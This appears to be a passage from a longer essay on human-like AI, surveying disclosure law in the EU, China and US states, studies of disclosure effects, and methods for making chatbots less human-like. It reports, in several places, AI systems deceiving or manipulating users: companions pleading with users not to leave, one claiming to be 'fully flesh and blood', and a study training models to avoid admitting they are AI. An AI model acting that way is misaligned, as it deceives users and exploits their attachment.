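Turkle's account partly supports the reply. She describes chatbots as the latest step in a process that began with toys such as Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, and continued with social media. The children who loved those toys are now adults who can generally tell a toy from a friend. Turkle would answer that the toys prepared them for chatbots. That may be true, but one could say of almost any series of gadgets that each prepared people for the next.

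Earlier media are a better guide to some of these effects than to others. Films and advertisements showed deferential women long before Siri, so chatbots at most add to an old stereotype. The comparison is less clear for children, because a child who talked back to the radio soon found out that the presenter couldn't hear, whereas a chatbot replies and may use the child's name. The history of radio gives almost no reason to worry less about false consensus and polluted surveys, because a radio could never fill in a questionnaire or pose as ten residents commenting on a proposed bypass.

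## Disclosure, less human-like design and legal limits

If software had to identify itself in public discussions, a councillor who heard from ten artificial residents could ignore them and count only the real ones. That rule would do little for someone who knows their companion is software but stays up late talking to it because it seems lonely. A developer could help that user by stopping the companion from pleading with them to stay. A government could ban such pleading, or stop companies from offering such companions to children.

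Telling people that they are talking to a machine, making systems less human-like and banning some uses can each prevent harms that the others don't. Most of the law so far concerns disclosure and children.

### The EU's duty to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know when they are interacting directly with one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* describe the aim as helping people make informed decisions and adjust their trust. National authorities handle most enforcement.

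The Commission published the guidelines on 20 July 2026. They don't bind the courts, but companies will probably follow them. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies four conditions for the disclosure duty in Article 50(1) to apply. The product must be an AI system and not a simple automatic reply, its provider must intend it for two-way exchange, the exchange must be direct, and the other party must be a human being. Because the exchange must be direct, a bank employee who checks an AI-drafted email and sends it herself has nothing to disclose. The duty presumably does apply to software that answers customers in her name without her reading the replies.

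A company need not disclose that a chatbot is an AI if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly and requires that there be "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant sold only to professional developers may qualify, but a chatbot on a consumer help page does not, since customers might think that staff write the replies. When disclosure is required, a sentence in the terms and conditions, a general banner about AI or the word "assistant" is not enough, so an airline cannot meet the requirement by introducing Nora as "your travel assistant".

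Some of the guidance requires more than a label at the start. A system must identify itself whenever a user asks about its nature, or when the conversation suggests the user is likely to be misled. The companion that called itself "fully flesh and blood" would violate this requirement if its maker offered it in the EU. Companions, and systems that give financial, legal or health advice, may also need to repeat the disclosure periodically.

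The rule for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a table or negotiating a contract, comes closest to solving the accountability problem. It requires an agent to disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. A restaurant owner who gets a call from an agent then knows who will owe any cancellation fee, which the owner couldn't learn from an "AI" label alone.

Article 50 also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes and any AI-written text they publish on matters of public interest. They may leave the text unlabelled if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. DLA Piper notes that the reviewer must have the competence, time and authority to reject the text. A lobbying firm that posted AI-written comments as ten residents would probably have to label all ten, while a private individual would not.

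Fraudsters who clone a daughter's voice are already breaking the law and won't add a label. Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, which could help telephone companies and websites detect it. But some content is exempt and people can remove the marks, so the absence of a mark doesn't prove that a human made something. If people came to treat unmarked calls as genuine, fraudsters who removed the marks could deceive them more easily.

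### California's bot law

California's 2018 law is much narrower. Abercrombie and colleagues describe it as forbidding bots to hide that they are artificial in order to make a sale or sway an election. Most of the comments on r/ChangeMyView had neither purpose. A companion chatbot that claims to be human just to keep a conversation going may also fall outside the law, unless a court counts the subscription as the sale.

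Abercrombie and colleagues point out that users rarely ask only once whether a system is human. After learning that it is a machine, a user may reply "Are you sure?" or "But you sound so real", and the system has to recognize that the user is still asking the same thing. A company that tests only "Are you human?" could miss failures to recognize these follow-ups.

Neither law bans believable mimicry or requires companies to work out its effects first, which are the two readings of the "bright line". A company can comply with Article 50(1) on launch day without knowing how its product affects people, and the product can mimic humans as closely as the company likes, provided it tells people they are dealing with an AI.

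### What people do once they know

Disclosure can change behavior substantially. In a 2019 field experiment, Xueming Luo and colleagues had either chatbots or human workers make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers. When they disclosed it before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. Customers considered the disclosed chatbots less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

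The disclosure made customers less trusting but not necessarily more accurate, since it gave them no new information about the product. The result also shows why a company might prefer not to disclose. Chatbots had a poor reputation in 2019, so the effect may well be smaller now that a billion people use them.

In a 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, people described a difficult situation and received a reply. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard than replies written by people, but they felt less heard if they believed the reply came from an AI. Labelling a reply as AI-written therefore takes away some of its comfort. That may benefit someone at risk of relying on the comfort too much, but not someone who just needed it that evening.

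Both experiments measured reactions to a single exchange. The best evidence on attachment over weeks is the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Friendlier versions of the AI increased attachment even though every participant knew they were talking to an AI, so disclosure didn't prevent it. The trial can't show whether disclosure weakened the attachment, because it had no group that believed it was talking to people.

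Repeated reminders are therefore a doubtful remedy for dependence. The user who was sad to be "venting to an AI" already knew what it was, and a pop-up telling her again might only have made her feel worse. A reminder could still help someone who has lost track of time, or who has begun to suspect after months of conversation that the character is real. Companies could test the effect of reminders fairly cheaply by randomly varying how often they appear and following users for several months.

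Disclosure does not by itself help people whose messages a system misreads. If a system wrongly summarizes Ruth's message to Sam as saying she is happy to miss the dinner, a label on the summary helps her only if it prompts him to check.

### Rewriting one reply

Making a system less human-like is difficult at the level of individual sentences. In "Mirages", for example, Abercrombie and colleagues rewrote a chatbot's reply about sun on the skin to remove the word "I".

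The most useful edit replaces "I understand" with a reference to the training data. Readers no longer have to imagine someone who understands, and they learn roughly where the claim came from. But the new wording could also mislead, because it sounds as if somebody had examined the data and found that many people enjoy the sensation, when the model has only produced a likely sentence.

The rewrite is also longer than the original (58 words to 51), and two of its three sentences are still about what language models lack. "Many people find it warm and comforting" would answer the question in seven words without suggesting a speaker or explaining what language models lack. Some users would find that abrupt, but others might prefer it, since many of the raters in the HumT study who chose less human-like replies liked more information in fewer words.

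Abercrombie and colleagues want developers to consider the context rather than remove every human cue from every product. They worry less about people who shout at a robot vacuum cleaner than about a chatbot whose maker calls it "empathetic". They also relay a suggestion to adjust a synthetic voice's pitch so that listeners can hear it isn't human. This could help people who answer the telephone, because the voice would show throughout the call that they are talking to a machine.

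### Twenty-eight kinds of edit

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 ways people might make a system's text less human-like. Nine came from earlier research, and the rest came from edits by 350 American participants, who marked and rewrote what seemed human in chatbot replies from 700 exchanges. Some of the changes remove opinions, empathy or the word "I", while others add sources or a statement that the system is an AI.

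Making a reply less human-like often takes more than one edit. In "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?", a designer would have to remove at least the pronoun, the claim to sympathize, and the question that suggests curiosity. These edits leave nothing of the reply, which is fine if the user wanted a recipe but not if the user had just written about a death.

An edit can also backfire. One reply claimed that the system had been a teenager from 2008 to 2012. A participant changed "young teenager" to "young AI", which disclosed that the system was an AI but kept the invented childhood. A company that inserted "AI" wherever a reply mentioned a person would produce many sentences like this.

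Some participants removed words like "maybe" because they suggested a mind that could doubt, while others added them to make a statement accurate. Adding them is surely the better way to avoid misplaced trust, since an assistant that says a drug "is safe" when the evidence is mixed is more dangerous, even though it sounds more like a machine.

Participants also regarded mistakes as human and corrected them. Errors are worth correcting anyway, but correcting only the spelling and grammar could make a system seem more reliable than it is. Making text less human-like therefore does not necessarily make it less harmful, and developers need to know which harm an edit is meant to prevent.

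There is little evidence about which edits make a system's output seem less human. Cheng and colleagues found that only five of 11 earlier papers proposing such edits had tested whether they reduced anthropomorphism. Their own study collected edits but did not test how they affected other readers. They also expect that what seems human-like will change over time. One participant thought "Great!" was human-like, but it no longer seemed very human to them because they had learned that chatbots put such words before almost everything.

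### Training a model to sound less human

Cheng and colleagues developed DumT, a method that uses HumT, their score for human-like tone, to train a model to produce fewer human-sounding replies. They started with pairs of replies to the same prompt, each marked with the reply people preferred, and kept 500 pairs in which the preferred reply had the lower HumT score.

They then applied direct preference optimization, a common training method that makes preferred replies more likely. For each prompt x, it adjusts the model to reduce

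−log σ( β [ log (P_new(s | x) / P_old(s | x)) − log (P_new(s′ | x) / P_old(s′ | x)) ] )

P_old is the probability of a reply under the original model, and P_new is its probability under the model being trained. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. The expression shrinks when training raises the probability of s by a larger factor than that of s′. Over many pairs, the model learns what the preferred replies have in common, which here includes a less human tone.

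Training the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 took three hours on a single graphics processor. The trained model scored lower on HumT than both the original and a control model trained on 500 preferred replies without regard to tone.

It is harder to tell what the model lost through this change. On RewardBench, a standard set of tests, DumT did better overall than the original. But the control model improved by about as much, so the gain probably came from the extra training rather than the plainer tone. DumT did worse on the part that tests ordinary chat, where the answers marked correct tend to have openings like "Sure, I can help with that!" Its gain in reasoning may be partly due to how the test was put together. In one set of mathematics questions, the word "I" appears in 94 percent of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model that had learned to avoid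 "I" could choose correctly without checking the mathematics.

People liked the two models' replies about equally. That comparison covered only the 30 percent or so of test prompts where DumT's reply was noticeably less human-like. On the other prompts, the training had changed the tone little or not at all.

The researchers did not test whether DumT's users trusted it less or became less attached to it, but other trials give some reason to hope so. Kirk and colleagues found that colder versions of a model produced less attachment, with no measurable loss of emotional health. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm made it less accurate, while training it to be cold did not. A cooler default therefore seems reasonable for general assistants, and users who want a friendlier tone could ask for one.

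A more impersonal tone won't help when a summary is wrong, though. "Maya is upset about the booking" already sounds fairly impersonal, and it would still lead Sam to console the wrong sister.

### Imagining the failure first

In 2021, Bender and colleagues recommended pre-mortems and value sensitive design, which both start before anyone has written a reply. In a pre-mortem, the team behind a new companion app might imagine that it is 2028 and they have had to withdraw the product.

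One member might write that an update erased the characters' memories and thousands of users grieved. Another might write that the system learned to make users feel guilty for leaving because the company rewarded it for long conversations. A third might write that half the users turned out to be 13. Each story suggests a precaution to take before launch, such as keeping old versions available or leaving conversation length out of the training reward. People often find it easier to explain a failure they have been told to assume than to criticize a plan their manager likes.

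Value sensitive design distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a product, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by other people's use of it. For a tool that summarizes group chats, someone who uses it to read the summaries is a direct stakeholder, and someone whose messages it summarizes for others is an indirect one. The designers would ask both groups what matters to them. They might write short scenarios about life once everyone has the tool, or consult people with direct experience of the problem, such as someone whose sarcasm colleagues often miss.

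Sam would probably ask for a short summary. Ruth might ask that it quote her words and not describe her feelings. The method reveals such a conflict but doesn't settle it, and Ruth isn't a customer. Still, it is the design method here most likely to help her, because it doesn't assume that a human-like tone causes the harm.

Both methods help fulfil the duty of foresight, but a company can use them, ignore the results and tell nobody. A legal duty to report them would make that harder, and China now has one for some products.

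### China's rules for emotional interaction

China's measures on anthropomorphic interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government bodies issued them in April, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's translation of the full text (2026), they cover services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools are not covered unless they involve such interaction.

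The December 2025 draft was less clear about its scope. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that its effect would depend on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text is closer to covering only companions, which makes it easier to follow but may exclude many of the people it is meant to protect. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, most of the British adults who had turned to AI for company or support had used a general-purpose assistant. A provider could argue that the text doesn't cover such an assistant because it is made to answer questions, even if some users confide in it every night.

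Several of the duties match harms that researchers have observed:

- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not hold the user back by continuing the conversation. This would forbid the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found on five of six companion apps.
- Providers may not make it their goal to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence.
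- They must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and give a more prominent warning to anyone who shows signs of dependence.
- They need separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information from conversations.
- If a user appears to be at risk of suicide, they must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

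The last duty could save lives, but providers can fulfil it only by monitoring intimate conversations. Users who know this may stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who have nobody else. The measures also forbid content that violates "socialist core values" or endangers national security, so monitoring that protects suicidal users could also expose political dissenters.

Children get the strictest protection. Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to offer other such services to a child under 14. They must also identify young users and give them a special mode that has time limits and lets parents block particular characters.

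For adults, the measures forbid chatbots from pleasing users so excessively that it causes dependence and damages their real relationships. This rule covers much of what worries researchers about flattery, but it will be hard to apply. Nobody has established how much agreement is excessive, and a regulator would have to show that the chatbot caused the damage, which has been difficult even in randomized trials.

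China's rules for AI companions carry small fines. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $30,000, for violations that harm someone's life or health. A fine that size would hardly affect a large company, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would matter much more. The law firm thinks the rules probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

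Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), writing in the social science journal of Sun Yat-sen University, argue that the measures define vulnerable people too simply. The measures give special protections to the young and the old, and Dong and Wang would also consider users' mental condition. This makes sense, since a depressed 35-year-old may be in more danger than a cheerful 70-year-old, but it would require companies to collect or guess at even more sensitive information.

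Of the measures' requirements, the safety assessment comes closest to a duty to foresee harm. A provider must assess its service and report to the provincial regulator before launch, after major changes, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers users' ages, how long they use the service and how the service handles emergencies. Companies must therefore reassess as they grow, when effects too rare to notice in a small trial may begin to appear. The measures don't require a randomized trial or any proof that the service is harmless.

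China's new regulations on anthropomorphic AI services do not treat mimicry as wrong in itself. They prohibit virtual partners for children but leave most other uses open. The Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that they also encourage companies to develop such services for child care and for keeping older people company.

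### American state laws

The United States has no comparable federal law, so states have written their own. By mid-2026, twelve states had enacted laws on companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. Many of these laws have not yet taken effect. The table shows the main rules discussed here as they stood on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Applies from | Main requirement |
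|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | No hiding a bot's identity to make a sale or influence a vote |
| EU ban on emotion recognition | February 2025 | No inferring emotions from faces or voices at work or in education |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Regular disclosure and referral to crisis services |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Disclosure, crisis protocols and extra protection for minors |
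| China's measures | July 2026 | Limits on emotional services, with safety assessments |
| EU Article 50 | August 2026 | Disclosure of AI systems and some AI content |
| Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 | January 2027 | Disclosure, crisis protocols and limits on manipulating minors |
| New York's law on minors | January 2027 | No "unsafe" companion features for under-18s |

In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, Gluck (2026) calls SB 243 the first comprehensive attempt by a state to regulate companion chatbots for minors. The law requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

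The words "if they know" let a company avoid duties by not finding out. California has since tried to fix this. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a bill signed on 10 September requires operators either to determine every user's age or to protect everyone as if they were minors. Determining age means collecting more data from adults. Protecting everyone would give adults a more limited product, although some of the protections might benefit them too.

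Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that California legislation from September will also require chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they did about them and submit to an independent audit. This is a stronger version of the pre-mortem because someone outside the company checks the work. It also comes closer to the duty of foresight than anything in Article 50(1).

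The laws that take effect in January regulate design more closely. Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors. IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* gives the examples of imitating a romantic partner and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. New York's law bans 12 kinds of feature for users under 18, and LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that one of them is pretending to be human. The state attorney general will be able to ask a court to shut down a chatbot that breaks the rules.

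New York will have something like the bright line as a prohibition for children, while adults will get reminders and crisis referrals. Age is a rough guide to who needs protection, as the critics of the Chinese measures point out, but legislators can defend it more easily than a test of loneliness.

Enforcement of chatbot laws varies by state. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that people in Oregon and Washington can sue a provider themselves instead of waiting for the state to act. This matters for small harms, which officials rarely pursue, although someone attached to a companion chatbot may not want to sue its maker. Federal pressure could weaken all of these laws, since President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

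### Reading emotions at work and in school

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned employers and educational institutions from using AI systems to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a call center can't use software to judge from an employee's voice whether she is angry. The ban applies even if the software is accurate, because it would still give a manager power over feelings the employee may have good reason to hide, and she can't easily refuse to be monitored.

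The Act's ban on emotion recognition does more about misread social meaning than any other rule here, but the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as faces and voices. If an assistant summarized the staff chat at Ruth's hospital and reported that she seemed resentful, her manager might act on the summary. The ban probably wouldn't apply, because the assistant had only her words.

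Outside work and education, organizations may often use emotion recognition as long as they tell the people exposed to it. DLA Piper stresses that telling people does not make an otherwise forbidden use lawful. The EU therefore treats disclosure and prohibition as separate protections, which seems right, since a notice would do little to help an employee who can't avoid the system.

### The case for human-like systems

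Developers have both commercial and non-commercial reasons to make systems more human-like. In *Towards Anthropomorphic Conversational AI Part I*, written for the technology company Alibaba, Wei, Li and Ding (2025) cite studies suggesting that human-like systems communicate more efficiently and make users more satisfied and engaged. They consider such behavior especially desirable in education, customer service and healthcare.

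Their own experiment shows that developers can achieve it. Volunteers exchanged more than 3,000 rounds of conversation with the same character, which ran either on an ordinary language model or on a framework with separate modules for tasks such as memory and judging the user's mood. Other people rated the framework's conversations as more socially intelligent. The experiment didn't measure whether students would learn more from such a character or patients would recover faster.

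Accessibility is probably the best argument for human-like design. Someone who reads poorly, has trouble seeing a screen or struggles with menus can explain a problem aloud in ordinary words. Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' study also found human-like replies easier and more natural to deal with. But most of this benefit comes from being able to hold a conversation. If the airline removed the name Nora and the system's claim to hate cancellations, the stranded passenger could still say what had happened and get another flight.

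Engagement is a weaker argument for human-like design, because it may benefit the company more than the user. Abercrombie and colleagues describe research in which people confided more in a system that seemed to confide in them, even when its confidences were "patently disingenuous". A therapist might want a patient to open up in this way, but a company that keeps the transcript has reasons to want it other than helping the user.

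Training a model to seem human can also conflict directly with disclosure. In *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to chat as a plausible friend would, down to the delay before each message. They gave a conversation zero points if the system revealed that it was an AI, which they classed as a fatal failure along with unsafe advice. A company could display a label beside such a model, but the model would still have learned to avoid the honest answer that EU guidelines require when a user asks. The best version met the researchers' strict standard in only 39 percent of test cases, so there is still time to change what such models are trained to do.

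Human-likeness may be part of what makes AI companions, practice interviews and some kinds of therapy helpful, but nobody has properly separated its effect from that of the content. A trial could give patients two versions of a chatbot like Therabot with the same exercises, one warm and one plain. If the plain version worked as well, the warm one would be justified only if people liked it enough to keep using it.

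### Proposals for a full ban

Some people think governments already know enough to act. Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* argues that "Robots should look and sound like robots" and that letting AI appear human has no benefit. It also predicts that companies will exploit the confusion between AI and humans to demand rights for AI and so entrench their power.

A ban would protect people who ignore labels and people who become attached despite reading them. It wouldn't rely on companies to assess themselves, or on researchers to detect effects that develop slowly while millions of people are already using a product. It would also settle the conflict between a company's interest in keeping users engaged and their interest in being able to leave.

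Believable mimicry of humans does have some benefits. People who have lost the ability to speak use synthetic copies of their own voices, and students can practice for job interviews with a simulated employer. A full ban would go further than the 2021 warning, which included a call for research on the benefits.

A legislature would also have to define "lifelike". In Cheng and colleagues' study, about 80 percent of the replies contained something that at least one participant found human-like. Some participants objected to long answers because the length suggested thought, and others considered any response to the user human-like. A law based on impressions like these could forbid nearly every chatbot. A law based on a short list of features would be clearer, but companies could look for human-like features it left out.

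A ban on lifelike software would mostly restrict companies that obey the law. Anyone can download a capable model and instruct it to play a human, and romance fraudsters would keep doing so. The ban might still help a little, because people who had never encountered such software in legitimate products could find it more suspicious. However, they might also be easier to fool because they would have had no practice with it.

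A narrower ban would forbid systems from claiming a human identity, a body, a past or feelings for the user, except in fiction that an adult has requested. It would prohibit the widower's chatbot girlfriend from claiming to have had a childhood or a bad knee, but would still let a chatbot play a skeptical employer for the student. It would also allow a companion that an adult had knowingly chosen, even if that person had stopped answering their sister's calls.
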